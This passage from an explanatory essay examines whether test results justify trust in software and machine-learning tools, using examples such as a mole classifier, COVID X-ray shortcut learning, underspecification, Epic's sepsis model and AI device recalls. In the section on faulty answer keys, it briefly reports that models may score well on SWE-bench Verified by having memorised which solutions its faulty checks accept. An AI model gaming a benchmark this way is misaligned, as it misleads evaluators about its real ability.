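The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose the company had really taken two photographs each of 500 diseased lesions, and the network always got both right or both wrong. The company would then have only 500 independent cases, and the interval for sensitivity would widen to between 87.1% and 92.3%. This change is small, but independence matters far more when a company sees no failures and wants to make a very strong claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, assessed a nuclear plant's protection system under varying degrees of doubt about independence. They concluded that simply assuming independence can make such assessments "extremely optimistic".

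### A tool that never failed

Unlike the mole company, the thermometer company may see no failures. Suppose it feeds its software n simulated sensor signals, chosen at random from those the thermometer will meet in use, and the software displays the right temperature every time. The company can then work out how common failures could be, but it cannot conclude that the software never fails, since the tests could have missed a rare fault.

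If the software fails on a share p of signals, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that its software fails on fewer than 3 signals in 1,000. To claim fewer than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 failure-free tests. If the software fails once, the company would need about 47,000 tests in total.

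Greater confidence also requires more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield et al., 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure. Its assessors can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

The company may instead want to know how long the thermometer will keep working without an error. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it requires the company to say what it believed about the failure rate before the tests. Statisticians call these beliefs the prior, and the updated beliefs after the tests the posterior. A company that claims no knowledge at all might choose a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these rates is 1/(n + 1). After n failure-free tests, the probability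 that the next m uses will also be failure-free is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is only slightly more than one half. So after 30,000 perfect tests, the thermometer still has about an even chance of displaying at least one wrong temperature in its next 30,000 readings.

This is consistent with the rule of three, which gave a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A tool just under that limit would still fail about three times, on average, in 30,000 uses. The difference matters to a hospital that takes a million readings a year, but a nurse who takes one reading can largely ignore it, because her chance of a wrong temperature is about 1 in 30,000.

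### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some uses, even one failure in 30,000 would be far too many. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

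If a program has run continuously for some number of hours without failing, and the observer started with no particular knowledge of it, it has a 50:50 chance of lasting that long again. An observer who wants even odds that it will last another billion hours must therefore first watch it work for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

She might need less testing if she started with more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that she may have to start with almost as much confidence as she needs to end with. In one of their examples, the program must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and she can test it for only a thousand. She reaches 50% only if she believed before testing that the program had a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test has then added almost nothing to her confidence, which rests on whatever led her to the earlier belief.

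Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which the developers can rule out only with more testing.

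Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

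Engineers often make hardware more reliable by adding spare parts. The software equivalent is to have three teams each write a program for the same task and let the system take a majority vote. If each program failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a million million runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming independence without testing the combined system for as long as before. They cite a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Three networks trained on the mole company's photographs would probably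 miss many of the same odd-looking lesions.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day but testers can run it ten times a second, it would need about 16 months of testing instead of a million years. The mole classifier can also sort photographs much faster than patients arrive, but testers have to find out whether each answer is correct, which takes a biopsy and a pathologist.

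The problem is the amount of evidence, so better statistical methods would not solve it. The argument also applies whether or not people understand the tool. The designers' tests can support a failure rate of one in ten or one in a thousand, but not one in a billion. Yet people fly in aircraft that depend on software, so if they are justified in relying on it, they must have other evidence.

### What knowledge of the design adds

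The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the lower claim based on the developers' careful work and extensive analysis of the program. Engineers ran a large number of realistic tests only after the reactor was licensed, and these supported the one in 1,000 figure.

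Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bishop and colleagues introduced at City University London, combines earlier knowledge of a design with later test results. The usual Bayesian method requires an assessor to say how likely she thinks every possible failure rate is (her prior), which hardly anyone can do sensibly. In the conservative version, she makes only one or two statements that she can defend. The method then uses the prior that leads to the worst prediction among all those that fit her statements.

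Suppose the thermometer company's software has passed 1,000 tests without failure. Before the tests, the assessor gave it a probability P of being fault-free, meaning that it would never fail in this use. If it does have a fault, it fails at some unknown rate q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that she can put all her remaining belief on a single value of q, because spreading it over several values never makes the worst prediction any worse. After n failure-free tests, the expected failure rate is

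(1 − P)·q·(1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor does not know q, so she uses the value that makes this expression largest. The tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault with a high q, and a fault with a very low q does little harm. The worst fault has a q between these, low enough that the tests had a fair chance of missing it.

With P = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst q is about 0.00104. A fault with that failure rate would escape all 1,000 tests about 35% of the time. If the software passes them all, the probability that it has a fault drops from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 0.038 by 0.00104 gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

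With P = 0.1, the worst q is about 0.0021. The probability of a fault falls from 90% to 52%, and the bound on the expected failure rate is 0.0011. The same formulas also give the lowest possible chance that the next 1,000 uses will go without failure:

| Prior probability that the software is fault-free | Highest expected failure rate after 1,000 perfect tests | Lowest chance of 1,000 more perfect uses |
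|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00004 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.00028 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 48% |
| 0 | no bound | no bound |

By comparison, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.001 and a 50% chance of 1,000 more perfect uses. An assessor who starts with that prior would need about 25,000 perfect tests to reach the figure in the first row, so good evidence about the design can replace about 24,000 tests.

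In the last row, the method cannot give the assessor a bound even after 1,000 successful tests, because it has to allow for every prior that fits what she has said. An assessor who gives a prior of 0 and adds nothing else could, for example, be certain that the failure rate is one half. She would then consider the 1,000 successes an extraordinary coincidence and still expect failure half the time.

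A uniform prior would avoid this result, but Strigini and Povyakalo argue that it only seems cautious. An assessor who spreads her probability evenly over failure rates between 0 and 1 expects a faulty program to fail half the time, which sounds very pessimistic. But a few successes rule out most of the high rates, so she quickly becomes confident, and much of her confidence comes from a prior she chose for lack of a better one.

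The method also represents how quickly people lose confidence in such systems. If a software error makes the thermometer display one wrong temperature, the probability that its software is fault-free immediately drops to zero, and the last row of the table applies. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. Engineers who see an apparent design fault in a supposedly perfect system usually withdraw it and look for the cause.

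### Earning the prior

A high prior seems achievable for the thermometer, because its software applies one short formula that an engineer can check line by line. If the sensor can deliver only 4,096 different signals, the company can even test them all, and then it hardly needs statistics. Bishop and colleagues note that such exhaustive tests are very rare. They suggest that an expert might more often reason that a system does something simple, that its designers kept it simple, and that parts of it have been formally proved correct, so there is some chance that the designers got it completely right. They contrast this with a system that an expert thinks is "too complex to be correct". Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) likewise limit their work on the probability of perfection to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

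A company's record could also support the prior. If its last eight products were all fault-free, and it starts with no opinion about its own methods, a standard formula gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9, that the ninth will be too. Littlewood and Strigini consider even such modest results optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Strigini and Povyakalo add that nobody can be certain the earlier products were fault-free, only that they passed close scrutiny and worked for a long time without trouble.

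The mole classifier can't have a high prior probability of being fault-free, because it made 150 errors in its own test. Even if the company trained a better network that classified all 2,000 photographs correctly, the company would struggle to argue that this network might be fault-free. Proving that a program is correct requires an exact statement of what it should do, and nobody can state in terms of pixels what makes a lesion diseased. An engineer also can't inspect the learned rule and find it simple. Grote and colleagues say that there is no widely accepted mathematical theory of why and when deep neural networks do well on new cases, so the company couldn't appeal to its training method either. If the company's earlier networks had all made mistakes, that record would also count against the new one. An honest prior would be at or very near zero, where the tests give no useful bound.

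*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a weaker prior. An assessor needs only some confidence θ (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than a small number ε (epsilon), and no longer has to believe that the network might be perfect. If she is 90% confident that the network fails at most once in 10,000 uses, then 1,000 perfect tests bring the worst-case expected failure rate down to about 0.00014. This is not much worse than the 0.00004 in the table. But the worst-case figure can never fall below 0.0001, however many tests the network passes, because in the worst case the failure rate is exactly ε.

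Confidence levels off similarly in a more elaborate example for self-driving vehicles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 80% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and uses a target of 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new operating area, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier area raises it only to about 89.9%, and further evidence from that area would add little.

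The weaker prior makes the assessor's task possible in principle, but she still has to justify her 90%. Under the 2020 framework, she would collect evidence from the whole process of building and checking the network. For a learned classifier, much of this evidence would come from other tests, which would have the same limits. People are also bad at judging such small numbers. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon find out whether they were right. An expert in critical software sees few systems and seldom learns how reliable they were.

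Even careful engineers have been badly wrong about simpler systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments that failed despite thorough and costly procedures. The mole company would have less evidence than those engineers had. Conservative Bayesian inference has been applied to classifiers that choose between two labels, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this work as preliminary.

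None of this undermines the leaflet's 90% figure, which depends on counted errors rather than a prior. The problem arises when a company wants to claim that a learned system almost never fails.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations assume that whoever marks the tests never makes a mistake, a condition Bishop and colleagues state for their example with 4,602 demands. In practice, markers both miss failures and fail correct answers. If a marker overlooks half of all failures, n tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 6/n instead of 3/n. If the marker wrongly fails one correct answer in 1,000, even a flawless tool will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, so the company could never show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

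The mole company uses pathologists' diagnoses as the correct answers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 lesions they diagnosed as diseased were healthy. A perfect classifier would label those 20 healthy and score 98% on the 1,000 lesions. A classifier that had learned the pathologists' habits from its training photographs might label them diseased and get credit for 20 mistakes. The company would then rank the worse classifier higher, and a larger test set with the same kind of diagnoses would make it more confident in that ranking.

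A widely used test of AI programming systems had this problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, and automatic checks decide whether each solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models had often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, so the percentage would probably be lower among the other 362. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every task correctly could score as low as 84%. A system could score higher if it had seen the tasks in training and learned which solutions the faulty checks accept. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so their high scores may partly reflect memory.

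## Whether reliability in tests carries over to use

The narrow intervals around the leaflet's figures apply to the doctor's clinic only if her patients resemble the people in the test photographs in the respects that matter, which is premise 3. If that premise is false, the tool may be much worse for her than the leaflet describes, even though the company was honest, drew a large sample and diagnosed every lesion correctly.

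### One population for test and use

The statistical version of premise 3 is that test cases and later cases are independent draws from one population. Suppose the lesions in the company's test and those the doctor later sees are all drawn at random from the same population, and no draw affects another. The share of diseased lesions that the classifier detects in the test is then a good estimate of the share it will detect in the clinic. But a random test set supports claims only about the population it came from. Grote and colleagues say that statistical learning theory gives no guarantee of how a model will perform on cases from a different distribution.

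Huang and Grote (2026) agree in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that opacity makes no difference to such an estimate. But if there are two urns, a defender of the argument needs another reason to think the test result carries over.

A different mix of cases is enough to change the result. Let wₖ be the share of diseased lesions that are of kind k, and sₖ the share of that kind that the classifier detects. Its overall sensitivity is the sum of wₖ·sₖ over all kinds. Suppose the classifier detected 95% of the company's 800 large diseased lesions and 70% of its 200 small, early ones. It then detected 760 + 140 = 900 of the 1,000, which is the 90% in the leaflet. If half of the diseased lesions in the doctor's clinic are early ones, the sensitivity there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, well below the company's interval of 88.0% to 91.7%.

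The company could solve this problem by publishing a separate figure for each kind of lesion, so that the doctor could weight them by her own mix. But this works only if the figures for each kind stay the same, and a different camera could change them too. So could a change in the disease. Grote and colleagues mention that the virus behind COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. They also describe shifts that a model causes by being in use, because people act on its predictions. (The share of patients who have the disease at all may differ as well, which matters for how much to believe a single output.)

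A test set can also contain many photographs but cover few clinics. If the company collected its 2,000 photographs from three clinics, it has a good estimate of how the classifier does in those three. But the doctor works in a fourth, and the company must predict how the classifier will do there from a sample of only three clinics. More photographs from the same three would narrow the interval in the leaflet but add little to what she knows about how the classifier will do in her own clinic.

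### Judging that test and use are alike

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in a 1993 article on the sociology of testing that this problem affects every test. People test a technology to predict how it will perform in use, and they can do so only if they judge the test and the use to be similar in the relevant respects. The test can't show that this judgement is right. Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missiles provides a well-known example. The United States fired its test missiles from California towards an atoll in the Pacific, and critics doubted that their accuracy there would carry over to a wartime flight over the North Pole, a doubt they could hold without disputing the test results.

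The judgement is easier to defend for the thermometer, because its engineer can work out what might disturb the reading. The mole company can only guess that lighting and skin tone matter, and test those, but a feature no dermatologist would think of could matter just as much.

### Shortcut learning

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole they suspect is cancerous. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues found that a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on these ink marks, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues recount in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the data its developers collected but not when the model is used.

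It comes about in four steps:

1. In the training photographs, ink appears mostly next to diseased lesions.
2. Responding to ink lowers the penalty in training, and ink may be easier to pick out than a ragged border, so the network comes to rely on it.
3. The developers set aside some of the same photographs as a test set, so ink predicts disease there too and the network gets a high score.
4. In the clinic, the doctor photographs a mole before anyone has drawn on it, and the cue is gone.

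Suppose 600 of the company's 1,000 diseased test lesions had ink around them, and the classifier detected 590 of those but only 310 of the other 400. The sensitivity in the leaflet would still be 90%, but for the doctor, who never photographs an inked lesion, it would be 310/400, or 77.5%. The company could have found this out from its own test set by scoring the two groups separately, but only if someone had suspected that ink might affect the results.

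The best-documented case concerns chest X-rays. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in X-rays with great accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different places. They built a similar collection, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, and 408 with it, which others had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a network can do well on such data by learning to recognise the dataset instead of the disease.

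DeGrave and colleagues also built a second collection, in which both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached about 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other, losing about half their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better, and counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either.

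The researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the networks' output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers then swapped these letters between images. Replacing the marker in one positive radiograph with one from a negative radiograph cut the odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned by a factor of about 280. The network still classified the image as positive, so the marker was not its only cue. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

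DeGrave told *Diagnostic Imaging* ("Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI") that hospitals had probably not used these networks on patients, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Better data can also remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found them in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. However, the second collection in the 2020 study seemed well matched, and networks trained on it still failed elsewhere.

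Some philosophers think the problem is luck. Grote and colleagues report Vandenburgh's view that a model yields knowledge only if it picks up on the right features and would have been right in somewhat different circumstances. A network that correctly labels an inked mole "diseased" because of the ink fails this test, since it might well have missed the same mole without ink.

### Underspecification

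A network that relies on ink may be the best possible by the company's own measure, because the ink reflects the surgeon's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different failure, which can occur even without such a conflict in the training data. Many settings of the weights may do equally well on the test set while using different features, and nothing in the training procedure favours one over another. They call such a procedure underspecified. Arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights, then determine which network training produces.

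In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs of everyday objects, changing only the random starting point. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on altered versions, such as heavily pixelated ones. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which had first been trained on a far bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

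| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |

The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% is expected under a severe distribution shift. Underspecification shows up in the standard deviations. On ordinary photographs the copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied roughly twenty times as much. If their scores followed a bell curve, some would have classified about 15% correctly and others about 25%. A developer couldn't have picked the better copies in advance, because a copy's score on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its score on altered ones.

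D'Amour and colleagues found milder versions of the same effect in models intended for clinics. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. For one fairly dark type, with 798 cases, the copies' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). For another type, the variation was consistent with chance, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

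The mole company's test therefore describes the network it shipped but doesn't show how that network will behave with a new camera. If the company had restarted the training with different random numbers, it might have printed the same leaflet for a tool that behaved differently in the doctor's clinic. Duede's argument that test scores alone cannot justify reliance on neural networks draws on this result.

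These experiments are about six years old, and their networks are small by today's standards. More training data improved BiT's accuracy on every altered set in the table, so later models may well perform better under many shifts. But the extra data didn't make the copies agree. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of an early language model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, yet the correlation between their answers and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Repeating this with one of today's largest models would mean training it many times, so direct evidence about such models is likely to remain scarce.

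Researchers still treat both failures as current problems in recent work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 imaging models proved useful in clinics. Citing earlier work, it adds that shortcut learning affects other diseases and other kinds of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. Huang and Grote describe machine learning practice in 2026 as "rife with cases" of models that do very well in training and fail in real settings. Neither work measures how common such failures are in the newest models, and the best recent measurements come from a much simpler system that hospitals use.

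### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

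In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, a test on data from places or times the developers did not use. They examined about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 patients at their own hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model produced alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

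Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, though it comes to about one such patient for every 38 flagged. The point about thresholds is weaker, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

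Singh offered another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and discarded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection, much as the skin classifier detected that a surgeon already suspected cancer. Detecting what a doctor already suspects is of little use to a hospital that wants early warning.

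This first version was a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a risk score, and Epic said its customers could see the whole formula. So premise 3 can fail for a tool that isn't opaque. The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

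Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. It combines many small decision trees, which makes its predictions harder to explain. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. The researchers found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version's 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. To compare the four systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

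| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic's own figures therefore carried over fairly well this time, at least as a rough guide to the AUC. But staff act on alerts, not the AUC, and a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Oregon's threshold but not at Emory's. The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the sensitivity there was about 42%.

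Two further evaluations from 2026 show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on how researchers set up the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained the second version at a Boston hospital network and ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients and scores. The mix of patients mattered more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

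Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a copy that had not been retrained, on 31,951 hospital stays. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then checked repeatedly during each stay whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one. These lower figures depend on the choice of time windows, and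 Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 in a similar analysis of the retrained versions. Still, a reader given only an AUC of 0.86 could not tell which of these situations it describes.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few devices attract as many independent studies as the sepsis model, but recalls give a broader, if cruder, view of how devices perform in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covered 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, or about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls mostly affected products whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data.

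This fits the idea that problems surface when a device is first used on real patients, but doesn't establish it. A recall can result from a fault that has nothing to do with what a model learned. People also have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, and a device that nobody checks may never be recalled. So the 94% of devices without a recall include an unknown number that work less well than their makers' tests suggested.

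### External validation, local testing and monitoring

A defender of the argument can reply that retesting revealed these failures, and that premise 3 only needs more testing. If other hospitals have validated the mole classifier, the doctor's own clinic has tried it out and someone keeps monitoring the results, she no longer has to assume that her patients resemble the company's. This reply is largely right, but each remedy has drawbacks and leaves some questions unanswered.

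External validation requires other institutions to share or analyse their records, and someone has to determine the right answer for every case. Its main limit is that the next hospital may differ from all those in the study. At Michigan, the 95% interval for the AUC of the second sepsis model was narrow, from 0.81 to 0.83, because the study included more than 32,000 encounters there. The AUC varied much more than that between the four health systems. If we treat the four as a random sample of health systems (which they were not) and assume that AUCs follow a bell curve, a rough 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth runs from 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

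A shortcut may also work in the external data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in both of their collections. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and pass the external test. The researchers conclude that developers should also examine which features a medical model relies on before anyone uses it. Huang and Grote report that others regard such explanations of a model as only a sanity check and think cleaning the data or detecting unusual inputs is more efficient.

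Local testing is the most direct way to deal with differences between hospitals, but few institutions have enough data to do it as the Boston team did. The team retrained the sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own encounters and tested it on almost 200,000 more before deciding whether to use it. The network's two smallest hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, by the definition used for training. If the model detected 60% of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 50% to 69%. Local testing would be even harder for the doctor, who would need roughly 140 diseased lesions to measure the classifier's sensitivity to within about five percentage points. At 20 a year, collecting them would take seven years, and she would also have to send a pathologist the moles that the classifier labels healthy.

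But she may not need to know how well the tool works everywhere. Grote and colleagues describe Buijsman's proposal that an output can justify belief if the tool is reliable in a local range of circumstances around the case at hand. On this view, local testing is more valuable, and failures in distant hospitals need not undermine her belief. But the proposal relies on a measure of how similar two cases are, and someone still has to decide which similarities count.

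Monitoring can detect changes that happen after the initial tests, but only after the tool has affected some patients. It can also mislead, because the tool may change the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers could not rule this out, although the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version came into use. Running both versions silently would have been a better test, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

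If monitoring shows that a tool has become less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. Retraining produces new weights, and because of underspecification these may behave differently from the old ones in untested conditions. The earlier validation studies were done on the old weights, so the hospital has to decide how much testing to repeat.

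## From a reliable tool to a justified belief in a single output

Suppose the doctor's clinic has tested the mole classifier on its own patients and found the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the company did. Premises 1 to 3 then hold for her. She photographs one patient's mole, and the classifier labels it "diseased". According to premise 4, she is justified in believing that the mole is diseased because the tool is reliable, even though reliability is a rate over many cases and her belief is about one patient.

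### Goldman's process reliabilism

Premise 4 gets most of its support from process reliabilism, which Goldman stated in a 1979 paper, "What Is Justified Belief?". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Williams later called the resulting change "the Reliabilist Revolution". In the simplest version of the view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, regardless of what reasons the believer could give for it.

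Goldman added that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available and using it as well would have led her to give up the belief. Suppose the doctor read a report of healthy tissue last week and would remember it if she stopped to think. The classifier's reliability then doesn't justify her in believing that the mole is diseased.

Reliability in this sense is a tendency, not just a record of past successes. Durán calls it a propensity and follows William Alston, who held that a reliable instrument would usually deliver good results "over an appropriate range of cases". Much of the difficulty with premise 4 is deciding which range is appropriate.

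### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. He calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so he looks for "reliability indicators", facts about how people built, tested and used the algorithm that count in favour of its reliability. He sorts them into technical performance, scientific practice and social acceptance.

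Technical performance includes accuracy on known cases, robustness when conditions change, and the past successes and failures of the methods used. Durán's example of a failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because its developers had not tested the software well enough to find critical bugs.

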